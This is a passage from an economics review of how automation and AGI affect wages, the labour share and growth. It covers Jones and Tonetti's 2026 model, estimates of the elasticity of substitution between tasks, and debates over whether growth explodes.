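In Korinek and Suh's version with a fixed factor such as land, wages can fall while output grows. Suppose machines do everything and landowners receive 10% of income. Output is then proportional to (K + L)^0.9 and the wage to (K + L)^(−0.1), so if K + L increases a thousandfold, output rises about 500-fold but the wage halves. Land also lowers the return on capital until saving stops. Automation continues, so labour eventually stops being scarce even if there is a long tail of human tasks. In their simulation, wages peak after about 10 years and fall to the return on capital by year 25.

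Thompson and colleagues raise the same objection, with rare earth minerals as their example. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails when resources are scarce, but says the losses should be limited because AGI could help expand the supply of land and energy, and because the sum of wages and land rents would still rise. That sum does rise in the example above, where rents increase 500-fold, but workers who own no land receive none of the rents.

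### Two transitions

Either compute or algorithms can hold back the transition. When compute is the limit, methods for automating a task are available before there is enough compute to make them worthwhile. Machines take over the tasks of each group of workers in order, from the least to the most demanding. The group's wage falls gradually while its members are leaving a task and rises again once they have left, but total wages rise throughout.

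In the algorithm-limited case, compute is plentiful and firms automate a task as soon as someone works out how. Wages can then jump up or down. When a group loses its last protected task, its wage always drops, because that wage had included a premium for work that firms wanted to automate but couldn't.

The next table shows such a drop in the two-task example. There are 891 units of compute per worker when machines become able to do task 2.

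| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage before | 2.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 |
| Wage after | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Output per worker before | 2 | 30 | 238 |
| Output per worker after | 113 | 150 | 250 |

At σ = 0.5, output rises more than fiftyfold while the wage falls by 44%, and workers' share of income drops from almost all to 1%. At σ = 2, output hardly rises because firms were already producing well with little of task 2, but the wage still falls by two thirds.

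Korinek and Suh describe a case between the two, in which an advance makes many tasks automatable at once but firms haven't yet built the computers for them. At first, people keep doing the same work. Wages fall as firms add compute, then recover once people have left all of these tasks. Compute earns very high returns in the meantime, but these eventually fall to the level of other capital.

Thompson and colleagues expect a real transition to be a mixture, with compute holding back some tasks and algorithms others.

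### Will compute keep growing?

With AGI, output in Restrepo's model eventually grows as fast as compute. If compute also does research, growth is faster, at

growth of compute × (1 + 1/h)

where h measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If compute grows by 10% a year and h is 2, output grows by 15%. Restrepo concludes that AGI need not lead to an explosion in growth, since that would require an explosion in compute.

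But the model takes the growth of compute as given. If firms spent a constant fraction of output on new compute, and the cost of compute didn't rise, faster growth in output would let them add compute faster. Output would then become infinite in finite time, much as in the version of Aghion and colleagues' model where machines do all the research.

Thompson and colleagues worry, conversely, that compute will stop growing. Yearly gains in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013, although the chips used for AI kept improving for longer. If automating the remaining tasks costs much more than employing people and that cost falls slowly, investment in compute might level off before machines take over those tasks. Similarly, in Korinek and Suh's model, people keep adding capital only while its return exceeds 14% a year.

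Better algorithms reduce c(i) and can make up for slower chips. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 was equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in the compute used to train language models. They expect algorithms to reach theoretical limits as well, but don't say how close those limits are.

### Work that only people can do

Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute can replace people in every task. Sport, for example, is valuable because people are the ones struggling and winning. They add that people might want to work for its own sake once their basic needs are met.

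In slides for a conference talk, Restrepo replies that live sport and art would compete with AI-made entertainment, and that work with mainly cultural value is unlikely to be a bottleneck. Even if everyone valued some form of art without limit, only a few performers would earn growing wages.

The reply about performers concerns how income is divided among workers, and doesn't support the result that the labour share goes to zero. If there is a task that only people can do, and tasks are complements, the labour share tends to 100%, as in the earlier result for tasks that people keep forever. Restrepo's conclusion therefore depends on the other part of the reply, that people will accept substitutes for human performance or that its value will stop rising as they get richer.

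## Estimates of the elasticity

Many of the results so far depend on whether σ is below 1, and some, such as the ceiling on output, also depend on how far below. Economists rarely measure σ directly, because statistical agencies don't record the prices and quantities of single tasks. Instead they measure how strongly firms replace labour with capital when wages rise relative to the rental rate, and infer a limit on σ from that.

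### Why the usual estimate is an upper bound

The capital–labour elasticity can be far above σ because it also reflects firms handing tasks to machines when wages rise. In the earlier example, machine productivity is 1 − i, people are equally productive in every task and σ is 0.5. When capital per worker rises a hundredfold, from 1 to 100, the wage rises about tenfold relative to the rental rate, from about 1.7 to 16.4 times that rate, so the capital–labour elasticity is about 2. An economist who saw only these totals would conclude that capital and labour are strong substitutes, although the tasks are complements. If the cutoff had stayed fixed, the same rise in capital would have raised the wage 10,000-fold relative to the rental rate.

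An estimate above 1 is therefore compatible with any kind of task, while an estimate below 1 implies that tasks are complements.

Even the capital–labour elasticity is hard to measure, because technology changes at the same time as prices. If e is this elasticity, and A and B are the productivities of labour and capital as a whole, then

growth of K/L = e × growth of w/r + (1 − e) × growth of A/B

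Young (2025), in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*, reports that capital per worker in the US private sector grew by 1.7% a year between 1987 and 2021, while the wage grew by 0.9% a year relative to the rental rate. These figures are consistent with an elasticity of 1.9 if A and B grew equally fast, or with one of 0.5 if A grew 2.5 percentage points a year faster than B. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that it is impossible to tell which explanation is right from data on output, inputs and their prices. Every estimate therefore needs an assumption about technology, or a change in prices unrelated to technology.

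### The main estimates

*The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2014) attributes about half of the worldwide fall in the labour share since the early 1980s to cheaper investment goods. This explanation requires an elasticity above 1, because with an elasticity below 1 cheaper machines would have raised the labour share. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) finds a much lower value for US manufacturing. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) combines the results of 121 studies and finds an even lower one.

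| | Data | Source of variation | Capital–labour elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karabarbounis and Neiman | Many countries | Differences in how fast capital got cheaper | 1.25 |
| Oberfield and Raval, single plants | US manufacturing, 1987–2007 | Wage differences between local areas | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Oberfield and Raval, whole sector | US manufacturing, 1972–2007 | The same, plus shifts of sales between plants | 0.5 to 0.7 |
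| Young | 61 US industries, 1987–2021 | Yearly changes in inputs and productivity | 0.43 to 0.47 |
| Gechert and colleagues | 3,186 published estimates | Mixed | 0.5, or 0.3 with their preferred methods |

Oberfield and Raval compare plants in the same industry that face different local wages. At an elasticity of 1, every plant would divide its spending between capital and labour in the same proportion. At 0.4, a plant in an area with 10% higher wages spends about 6% less on capital relative to labour. Local wage gaps last for decades, so the comparison measures plants' long-run response.

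Wages might be high in some areas because workers there are more productive, which would distort the result. Oberfield and Raval therefore repeat the estimate using only wage differences that they can trace to climate and landscape, or to national booms in industries other than manufacturing. Climate and landscape affect wages because people accept lower pay to live in pleasant places. The estimates stay between about 0.3 and 0.6.

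The elasticity for the whole sector is higher because plants that use a lot of capital gain customers when wages rise. In the simplest version of the model,

sector elasticity = (1 − χ) × plant elasticity + χ × elasticity of demand

where χ measures how much plants differ in their use of capital. It is about 0.1 in US manufacturing. With a plant elasticity of 0.4 and an elasticity of demand of 3, the sector's elasticity is 0.66. The right limit on σ thus depends on what a model covers. For the tasks inside one plant it is 0.3 to 0.5, and for all the tasks in manufacturing it is 0.5 to 0.7, because buyers can switch to products that need less labour.

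Young estimates the elasticity by assuming that shocks to the productivity of capital, labour and bought-in materials are unrelated to each other, rather than by using local wages. The estimate is the elasticity that best reproduces how inputs and productivity move together. Complements are hard to distinguish from substitutes with this method. If income shares never changed, elasticities of 0.57 and 1.46 would fit the data equally well, and only the movement of the shares over time favours the lower value. At an elasticity of 0.43, Young finds that the productivity of capital fell by 1.0% a year while that of labour rose by 1.7%, which is consistent with the capital-depleting effect of automation.

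### Publication bias

The average published estimate is 0.9, close enough to 1 that many economists have felt comfortable using Cobb-Douglas. Gechert and colleagues argue that the average is this high largely because of selective publication. Researchers who get a negative elasticity usually try another method, because a negative value makes no sense, but they publish an estimate that is too high by the same amount because it looks plausible. If so, noisy studies should report higher elasticities on average than precise ones, and they do. By one of Gechert and colleagues' methods, a positive estimate is six times as likely to be published as a negative one. Estimates that just pass the usual test of statistical significance also outnumber those that just fail it by 30 to 9.

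Correcting for this bias lowers the average from 0.9 to about 0.5. Reaching the more widely quoted figure of 0.3 also requires preferring comparisons between industries to comparisons between countries, and using data on the price of capital as well as on wages. Estimates that rely only on wages are about twice as high as those that rely only on the price of capital. Both choices are defensible, but other economists could reasonably choose differently. The 95% confidence interval around 0.3 also extends to 0.6. Young also cites a survey of 77 studies of the US economy by Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, who consider values between 0.45 and 0.87 plausible.

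### Why one estimate is above 1

Glover and Short (2019) estimate an elasticity near or below 1, partly with data that Karabarbounis and Neiman made public, and conclude that capital accumulation can't explain the fall in the labour share. Comparisons between countries are also risky because countries differ in efficiency as well as in wages and prices. Gechert and colleagues cite an old argument by Marc Nerlove that these differences in efficiency push the estimated elasticity up.

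Some of the gap may be real, though. The plants that Oberfield and Raval compare in a given year can all buy the same machines. Over several decades, cheaper capital and higher wages also encourage people to invent machines for new tasks, and comparisons of long-run trends include the tasks those machines take over. Oberfield and Raval calculate that allowing for this response would move their estimate closer to 1, but not past it.

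The labour share can also fall when capital and labour are complements. Martinez (2019), in *Automation, Growth and Factor Shares*, models firms that each combine workers and machines in a fixed ratio but differ in how many tasks their machines can do. Together, the firms behave like an economy with an elasticity between 0 and 1. The labour share falls if the most automated firms automate further, and rises if the least automated ones catch up. Fitted to US data for 1972 to 2010, the model accounts for more than half of the fall in manufacturing's labour share. Oberfield and Raval also attribute the fall in manufacturing to changes in technology or offshoring. On their own, these changes would have cut labour's share by 20 percentage points between 1970 and 2010, but rising wages offset part of that.

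### How far below the estimates σ might be

Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3 because most estimates of the capital–labour elasticity lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and σ can't exceed that elasticity. This is a reasonable guess, but the estimates are also consistent with other values. If the true capital–labour elasticity is 0.3, σ should be below 0.3, and if it is 0.7, σ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.7.

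The gap between the capital–labour elasticity and σ depends on how many tasks are close to the cutoff. If machine productivity falls smoothly as (1 − i)^μ and people are equally productive at every task, the capital–labour elasticity is above 1 for every value of σ and μ, because any rise in wages makes many more tasks worth automating. With μ = 3 and σ = 0.5, it averages 1.3 as capital per worker rises from 1 to 100. Estimates of 0.3 to 0.7 don't fit this pattern and suggest that few tasks are close to the cutoff at any one time, perhaps because for most tasks a suitable machine either exists and is clearly cheaper or doesn't exist. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, the limit of what machines can do often determines the cutoff. When it does, a small rise in wages automates nothing and the measured elasticity is exactly σ.

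So σ may be only slightly below the measured values, at least for the plants and industries in these studies. But the estimates vary enough to leave the ceiling on output very uncertain. With half of spending automated, the ceiling is almost four times as high at σ = 0.7 as at σ = 0.3.

### The income of computers

Computers are a useful test because their price has fallen so far. If tasks are complements, that fall should have reduced computers' share of spending. Jones and Tonetti find that the share of US business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Jones attributes the decline to weak links, since the fall in price outweighed the spread of computers.

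The inference is weaker than it looks. Suppose computers do a set of tasks of length m, each at a cost c relative to the price of output. Their share of spending is then

m × c^(1−σ)

If computers had kept doing the same tasks while c fell to a tenth of its level in 2000, a drop in the share from 4.3% to 3.0% would imply a σ of 0.84, or 0.92 if c had fallen to a hundredth. If tasks were strong complements, such large price falls should have cut the share much more.

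But computers also took over new tasks, including much of the work of typists and travel agents. This raised m and offset part of the effect of falling prices. The next table shows how the implied σ depends on the growth in m.

| Growth in the set of computer tasks since 2000 | σ if computing became 10 times cheaper | σ if computing became 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Twice as large | 0.54 | 0.77 |
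| 3.5 times as large | 0.30 | 0.65 |

For σ to be 0.3 after a hundredfold fall in cost, the set of computer tasks would have to be about 18 times as large as in 2000.

The rise in the share in the late 1990s is evidence that growth in m matters. If the set of tasks had been fixed, the rise would imply a σ above 1, because computing was getting cheaper then too. More likely, firms were moving tasks to computers faster than the falling price was reducing what they spent on each task. Since new computer tasks push the share up, its later decline supports a σ below 1, but estimating σ would also require a count of the tasks. The data cover information processing equipment, so part of the decline might reflect a shift in spending from hardware to software.

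Jerbashian, in *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, groups information technology with intellectual property, which includes software. In data from nine European countries for 1996 to 2020, this kind of capital is a substitute for labour, while traditional capital such as buildings and older machinery is a complement. The elasticity between labour and ICT and IP capital rose until 2008 and then fell, but was above 1. This estimate includes the tasks that people lost to computers, so it is compatible with a low σ. The results suggest that computers take over human tasks more readily than older machines do. If AI is more like computers than like older machinery, estimates for capital as a whole probably understate how much work firms will shift to AI.

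### Whether one σ can describe very large changes

The estimates come from wage differences between American cities or from price changes over a few decades, but the models' long-run results concern machines that become thousands of times better. The CES aggregator holds σ constant over that whole range.

Growiec and Mućk (2015) drop this assumption and let the elasticity change with capital per worker or with the income shares when they fit production functions to post-war US data. If, for example, the elasticity were 0.5 today and rose by a tenth of its value each time capital per worker doubled, it would pass 1 once capital per worker had grown about 150-fold, and output would no longer have a ceiling. At the 1.7% growth rate in Young's data, capital per worker takes 41 years to double, so economists could easily miss such a slow change in the elasticity.

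However, a change in the measured elasticity doesn't prove that σ has changed. In the example with machine productivity of 1 − i, the capital–labour elasticity falls from 3.2 when there is one unit of capital per worker to 1.7 when there are 100, although σ is 0.5 throughout. It falls because each newly automated task adds less to the large set of tasks that machines already do.

Firms can also redesign tasks. *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2025) models production as a sequence of steps that firms group into tasks and then into jobs. Narrower jobs cost less in wages but require more coordination between workers. When AI can do some of the steps, firms may want to group the rest differently. They may also find a way to avoid a scarce step, as shops did when they let customers scan their own groceries. In a model with a fixed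 list of tasks, the cashier's work would remain a weak link forever. Redesign takes time, so σ is probably higher over fifty years than over five.

If tasks are defined as broadly as Jones and Tonetti define them, self-checkout is only a better way of taking payment, so the list of tasks stays fixed. But an estimate of σ for such broad tasks may be wrong for the narrower steps within them.

Quality causes a different problem, which Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb have studied as O-ring automation. In this setting, named after Kremer's model, a mistake in one task can ruin the work done in all the others. If a product needs ten steps and a person gets each one right 99% of the time, the product works 90% of the time. If a machine that is right 80% of the time takes over one step, and nobody catches its mistakes, the product works only 73% of the time, which reduces its value by 19%. If that step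 made up only 5% of the cost, the firm would refuse the machine even for free, although the cutoff rule implies that the firm should use it.

The loss also depends on how well the other steps go. If each of them were done correctly only 70% of the time, the same machine would lower the chance of a working product by less than one percentage point rather than 17, and the firm might well accept that loss. Improving the other nine steps therefore makes a reliable person at the tenth step more valuable. A person who hands over some steps may also have more time to do the rest carefully. In the standard model, how well a person or machine does a task never depends on who does the others, so no choice of σ can capture these effects.

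## Jones and Tonetti (2026): automation in past and future US growth

Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3, consistent with the estimates above. They use this value to calculate how much automation has contributed to US growth since 1950, and how quickly growth might rise as AI automates more. They call the numbers in their March 2026 draft preliminary, and slides that Jones showed in May contain slightly different ones.

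### Where TFP growth comes from

TFP in US private business grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. In a task model, TFP can grow because machines get better at their tasks, because people get better at theirs, or because general productivity rises in all tasks, for example when firms improve the quality of their products. Moving a task from people to machines isn't a fourth source of growth because, as noted earlier, the switch itself saves nothing.

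Automating a task saves money later, as machines improve at it faster than people do. Suppose a task costs $10 whether a person or a machine does it. If machines improve at it by 4% a year and people by 0.5%, and the wage and the rental rate don't change, then twenty years later the task costs $4.56 with a machine and $9.05 with a person.

Better machines matter in proportion to capital's share of income, and better workers in proportion to labour's share. Since the two shares add up to 1, this gives

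TFP growth = (general + human productivity growth) + capital share × (machine − human productivity growth)

The first bracket is what TFP growth would be if machines improved no faster than people. The second term is the growth added by machines improving faster than people.

To separate the two, Jones and Tonetti start from effective labour, AL. They can calculate A from output per worker and the labour share, and it grew by 2.3% a year. Part of that growth comes from automation, which concentrates the same workers on fewer tasks:

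growth of A = general + human productivity growth + hours freed/(1 − σ)

Here "hours freed" is the share of all working hours that people were spending on the tasks automated that year. At σ = 0.3, freeing 1% of hours raises A by 1.43%. If automation freed 1.7% of hours a year, it raised A by 2.4% a year, slightly more than A's total growth. General and human productivity together then fell by 0.1% a year. For TFP to grow by 1.2% a year, machines must have improved faster than people by (1.2 + 0.1)/0.35 percentage points a year, or 3.6 with unrounded inputs.

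People show hardly any measured improvement at tasks over the 73 years, partly because the official statistics already count rising education as additional labour, so it doesn't show up in TFP. Jones and Tonetti also suggest that a college graduate today is probably not much better at inverting a matrix without a computer than a graduate was in 1950.

### Counting automated tasks

Because no statistical agency records the hours that automation frees, Jones and Tonetti instead use the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. They assume that newly automated tasks had taken up at least as many hours, on average, as other human tasks.

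They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. Evolution made people good at walking and seeing but not at multiplying large numbers. When tasks are complements, people spend more hours on the tasks they are slow at. If machines take over those tasks first, automating each one frees more hours than average. In that case, −0.1% is an upper limit, and machines' lead of 3.6 points is a lower limit.

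They still needed to measure how much of the work was automated. They considered having research assistants search the literature on each industry, but instead used OpenAI's Deep Research, a language model that searches for sources and writes reports. In the car industry prompt printed in the paper, they first ask the model to list 100 essential tasks, such as engine assembly and windshield installation. People must be able to do each task in principle, and the industry must have needed it in 1950 as well as today. They then ask what fraction of each task was automated in 1957, 1967 and so on up to 2017. They average these fractions over all tasks to get β.

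For private business, this gives an automated share of 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. People therefore lost about 1.7% of their remaining tasks each year, at a fairly steady pace.

The method is rough, and Jones and Tonetti themselves call the measurement heroic. For example, the instructions for the car industry ask for the fraction of farms that had automated each task, presumably a leftover from the agriculture version. Jones and Tonetti plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

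A harder problem is that β depends on how finely the list divides the work. Suppose that, on a list of 100 tasks, the number automated rises from 33 to 81, so the number people do falls from 67 to 19. If the list had split ten of those 19 remaining tasks into four each, the number people do would have fallen from 97 to 49, out of 130, and the measured rate would be 0.9% a year instead of 1.7%. The hours freed would be the same, so the limits would still be correct but much less informative.

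The table gives the results by sector. The last column comes from the thought experiment described next.

| | TFP growth | Remaining tasks automated per year | General + human productivity growth (at most) | Machines' lead over people (at least) | Share of TFP growth lost without further automation (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, 1950–2023 | 1.2% | 1.7% | −0.1% | 3.6 points | 87% |
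| Agriculture, 1950–2021 | 3.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 3.2 points | 28% |
| Computers, 1987–2017 | 12.8% | 4.2% | 9.0% | 9.5 points | 20% |
| Motor vehicles, 1987–2017 | 1.7% | 2.4% | −0.5% | 5.5 points | 57% |
| Retail trade, 1987–2017 | 1.7% | 1.6% | 0.2% | 8.5 points | 50% |
| Software, 1987–2017 | 1.8% | 3.2% | 0.0% | 3.8 points | 50% |

### If automation had stopped in 1950

If machines had kept improving at their historical rate after 1950, but firms could have used them only for the third of tasks that machines already did, those tasks would have become extremely cheap. Because tasks are complements, spending on them would have shrunk. The capital share would have fallen from about a third to almost zero by 2023, but it actually rose to 42%.

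The boost from machines' faster improvement is proportional to the capital share, so it would have faded too:

lost TFP growth = (actual capital share − capital share without further automation) × machines' lead over people

The capital share would have averaged about 6% over the 73 years instead of 35%. Multiplying the difference by 3.6 points gives a loss of about one percentage point a year, or 87% of actual TFP growth.

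The other sectors all lose a smaller share of their growth. In most of them, the imagined stop to automation comes only in 1987, so losses have less time to build up. In agriculture it also comes in 1950, but capital earns a larger share of income there, which would have taken longer to fade, and machines' lead over people is smaller. The computer sector loses only 20% of its TFP growth, but this is 2.5 percentage points a year, more than in any other sector.

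The calculation assumes that machines, people and general productivity would have improved just as fast without further automation. Jones and Tonetti admit that this is unlikely, since researchers who couldn't automate new tasks would presumably have worked on something else. The loss would have been smaller if they had found ways to make people more productive, but it could have been larger if they had stopped improving machines that were already more than good enough.

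So automation contributed either nothing to TFP growth or nearly all of it, depending on how much of a machine's later improvement one credits to the switch. Jones and Tonetti compare this to asking how much new firms contribute to growth. Google added very little in its first year, but everything it has done since depended on its founding. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's (2026) summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts automation's contribution at about half. Like their January draft, it has machines improving 5 percentage points a year faster than people, so the estimates were still changing in the spring.

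### How far the results depend on σ and on the count

| Private business, 1950–2023 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, half the measured automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General + human productivity growth (at most) | 0.4% | −0.1% | −0.9% | 1.1% |
| Machines' lead over people (at least) | 2.2 points | 3.6 points | 6.2 points | 0.1 points |
| Share of TFP growth lost (at least) | 57% | 87% | 134% | not given |

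A higher σ makes automation look more important, because concentrating workers on fewer tasks raises effective labour more. At σ = 0.5, freeing 1.7% of hours would have raised A by 3.4% a year, well above the 2.3% in the data. The loss of 134% means TFP would have fallen without further automation.

That result is hard to believe because it requires general and human productivity together to have fallen by at least 0.9% a year for 73 years. Either σ is lower than 0.5 or the language model's count of automation is too high. If the count is right and neither general nor human productivity fell, σ can't be much above 0.25.

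The result weakens most in the last column, where half as much automation almost eliminates machines' guaranteed lead over people. The guaranteed loss from stopping automation would then be at most 0.04 percentage points a year, or about 3% of TFP growth. A plausible error in the task count could halve the rate of automation. Starting from a third of tasks in 1950, machines would have reached 64% by 2023 instead of 81%. The effect is the same if the count is right but newly automated tasks took only half as many hours as the average human task.

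These are lower limits, so automation's true contribution could still be large. But the claim that automation accounts for most of TFP growth depends on a language model's estimates of what machines did decades ago, and nobody has yet checked those estimates against an independent count.

### Infinite productivity in some tasks

The limited gain from improving old machines also applies to AI. To derive the ceiling on output given earlier, suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks with a share s of spending, and split the sum in the CES formula into these tasks and the rest:

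Y^((σ−1)/σ) = (sum over the AI tasks) + (sum over the other tasks)

With competitive markets, each part's share of the total equals its share of spending, so the second sum is (1 − s) × Y^((σ−1)/σ). The exponent is negative when σ is below 1. As the output of the AI tasks goes to infinity, the first sum therefore goes to zero and only the second remains. The new level of output, Y′, satisfies

Y′^((σ−1)/σ) = (1 − s) × Y^((σ−1)/σ)

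Y′/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which makes up 2% of US output, and to all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer. They assume that half of labour's income pays for cognitive work. Labour earns two thirds of income, so s is one third for cognitive work.

| Gain in total output | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
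|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (s = 2%) | 0.7% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work (s = 1/3) | 14% | 19% | 50% | 238% |

(The draft prints 18% for cognitive work at σ = 0.3, but the formula gives 19%.) When the share s is small, the gain is about s × σ/(1 − σ). In talks, Jones gives the simpler rule that an infinite amount of something raises GDP by its share of GDP. This is right at σ = 0.5, but at his preferred value of 0.3, the gain from software is less than half what the rule implies.

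Conversable Economist also reports a 19% gain, citing Jones's published essay, but for AI that replaces half of all inputs. For half of spending, the formula gives a gain of 35% at σ = 0.3 and 19% at σ = 0.2, so the essay may use a lower elasticity than the March draft.

The formula leaves out workers freed by automation. If former cognitive workers moved to the remaining human tasks and doubled the labour there, output at σ = 0.3 would rise by 48% instead of 19%. More capital and further automation would add to that gain over time, and the simulations are meant to account for both.

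### Simulating growth when research is automated too

In the simulations, firms spend a constant fraction of output on research. Because research uses the same mix of tasks as everything else, automating production also automates research. This creates a feedback loop that Jones and Tonetti call a flywheel. More ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks and raise output, and higher output funds more research.

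Let Q be the stock of ideas and R the spending on research. The number of new ideas each year is proportional to

R^λ Q^φ

with λ = 1 and φ = −2. These values come from earlier work on how quickly ideas get harder to find. They imply that when the stock of ideas doubles, keeping it growing at the same percentage rate takes eight times as much research spending.

Machine productivity in task i is Q^θK × f(i), and human productivity is Q^θL in every task, where Q is the stock of ideas. The exponents θK and θL measure how much ideas raise the productivity of machines and people. A 1% increase in Q makes people 0.5% more productive. In the first version of the simulation, which continues the history of private business, it makes machines 4.1% more productive. In the second, which Jones calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and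 the same increase in Q makes them 10% more productive.

Each version has three variants, one for each of the endings described earlier. In the baseline, the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero. In the variant where people keep some tasks forever, they keep 3% of tasks.

| | Continuing the past | Machines everywhere improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people at the start | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
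| Growth of income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | about 2.5% by 2075 | above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income compared with steady 2% growth | 13% higher in 2060 | 2.4 times as high in 2040 |
| Baseline in the long run | growth rises towards 19% | income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| If people keep 3% of tasks | growth falls towards 0.5% | growth falls towards the rate at which people improve |

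As derived earlier, the long-run capital share is 100% if machines do everything, zero if people keep 3% of tasks, and about 36% in the baseline. Growth can therefore explode while workers still earn almost two thirds of income, because the few tasks left to them remain scarce.

When the simulation continues past trends, the three variants look the same for about 75 years, so nobody could tell from growth or income shares in 2080 whether machines were going to take over the last tasks.

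The newer simulations in Jones's May slides barely change the slow version, in which income in 2060 is now 15% above trend instead of 13%. The fast version changes much more, with growth in 2040 now 13% instead of nearly 10%, and income in 2050 now 23.5 times the trend instead of 7.4 times. The dates in the fast version are only loose guides, because small changes in the inputs have very large effects once an economy is close to an explosion. The fast version also starts in 2020 with growth at twice the actual US rate.

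Part of the acceleration in the slow version comes from outside the feedback loop. To match the historical data, Jones and Tonetti include a drag on growth of 0.6 percentage points a year from other sources and let it fade slowly to zero. Its disappearance would add at least 0.6 points to growth even if automation never sped up. Growth rises by only half a point between 2020 and 2075, so the fading drag could account for a good part of the rise.

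### When the feedback loop explodes

In the baseline, whether growth eventually explodes depends on an index, Φ. It measures how much output per person rises after one trip around the loop if output starts 1% higher.

An extra 1% of output pays for 1% more research, which eventually raises the stock of ideas by λ/(1 − φ)%, or a third of a percent. In the version that continues the past, this makes machines 1.38% more productive and people 0.17% more productive. By the growth formula derived earlier for a shrinking human set, machine productivity counts in proportion to s/(1 − s), where s is now the long-run capital share. With s at about 36%, that ratio is 0.57. Output per person therefore rises by 0.17 + 0.57 × 1.38, or 0.95%. In general,

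Φ = (λ/(1 − φ)) × (θL + (s/(1 − s)) × θK)

With Φ at 0.95, each trip around the loop adds a little less than the one before. If the population grows at a rate n, output per person then settles down to growth of

Φ × n/(1 − Φ)

which is 19% a year for n = 1%. This number is very sensitive to Φ. At Φ = 0.9 it would be 9%, and at 0.5 only 1%. When machines everywhere improve like computers, Φ is 2.06, so each trip around the loop adds about twice as much as the last and growth explodes.

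The slow version also has a roughly even chance of exploding. Φ passes 1 if the long-run capital share is above 37.7%, compared with the 36% in the draft. Capital's actual share was already 42% in 2023. But the difference would hardly matter this century, because an economy with Φ slightly above 1 accelerates at nearly the same pace for decades as one with Φ slightly below 1.

Jones and Tonetti also give an approximation that uses numbers from the start of the simulation:

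Φ ≈ (human productivity growth + automation rate/(1 − σ))/growth of total output

For private business, Φ is (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7)/3, or about 1. With the other numbers unchanged, Φ would be about 0.8 if the elasticity σ were 0.1 and about 1.3 if it were 0.5. Stronger complementarity therefore weakens the loop as well as limiting what automation adds in the meantime.

Even a strong loop takes time. If output followed the simplest equation for an explosion, the time left would be

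1/((Φ − 1) × initial growth rate)

For the fast version, this is 1/(1.06 × 0.042), or 23 years. In the full simulation it is almost 40 years, because growth can't take off until machines do most of the remaining weak-link tasks.

### Objections to slow acceleration

Peter McCluskey published the most direct criticism on his blog, Bayesian Investor, in July 2026. He expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. He thinks AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems that could do only one thing gave way to systems whose learning carries over between tasks. Data that end between 2017 and 2023 would hardly show the effect. He also expects general-purpose robots by about 2030 and sees ordinary hardware engineering as the main remaining obstacle.

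McCluskey believes that Jones and Tonetti's model would produce his growth forecast with his assumptions, and a rough calculation supports him. Suppose machines can do everything from 2030 and improve by 10% a year, as in the fast simulation. Suppose also that capital starts at 2.5 years of output, firms invest 20% of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. Capital then grows by 3% a year at first and output by 13%. As machines improve, each one produces more output, so firms can invest in more new machines. By 2040, output would be growing by about 27% a year, and faster research would raise that further. The disagreement is therefore almost entirely about when robots will be able to do the remaining work, rather than about economics.

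In his talks, Jones answers mostly with historical examples. Driverless cars finished a desert race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in 2005, and more than 20 years later they still do only a small part of the driving. Electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy. In *AI and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) explains that a new technology needs complementary changes, such as redesigned factories, before its benefits appear. According to the blog Future Economist, he granted in a Berkeley lecture that technologists had been right about how fast AI would develop, but thought they might overlook obstacles to using it widely.

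History is weaker evidence if AI can help to remove those obstacles. An AI system might, for example, redesign a factory, which a steam engine couldn't do. Jones doesn't rule this out. In the same talk, he said he expected AI to change things profoundly within 25 years, though not necessarily within five. Jones and Tonetti expect reality to fall somewhere between their two versions.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model itself contains little that is specific to AI. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task by the same percentage. In practice, firms would direct research at the tasks that hold them back, since improving those is most profitable. If this made the last tasks less resistant to automation and lowered μ from about 3.9 to 3, Φ would rise from 0.95 to 1.4.

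AI might also change how research works by helping scientists combine existing ideas, which would raise φ, or search more efficiently, which would raise λ. Coey is right that this could change the long-run result, since raising φ from −2 to −1 is enough to lift Φ to 1.4. But starting from 2% growth, the explosion would still be more than a century away under the simple formula above. For it to happen within a few decades, AI would have to speed up automation directly, not just strengthen the loop.

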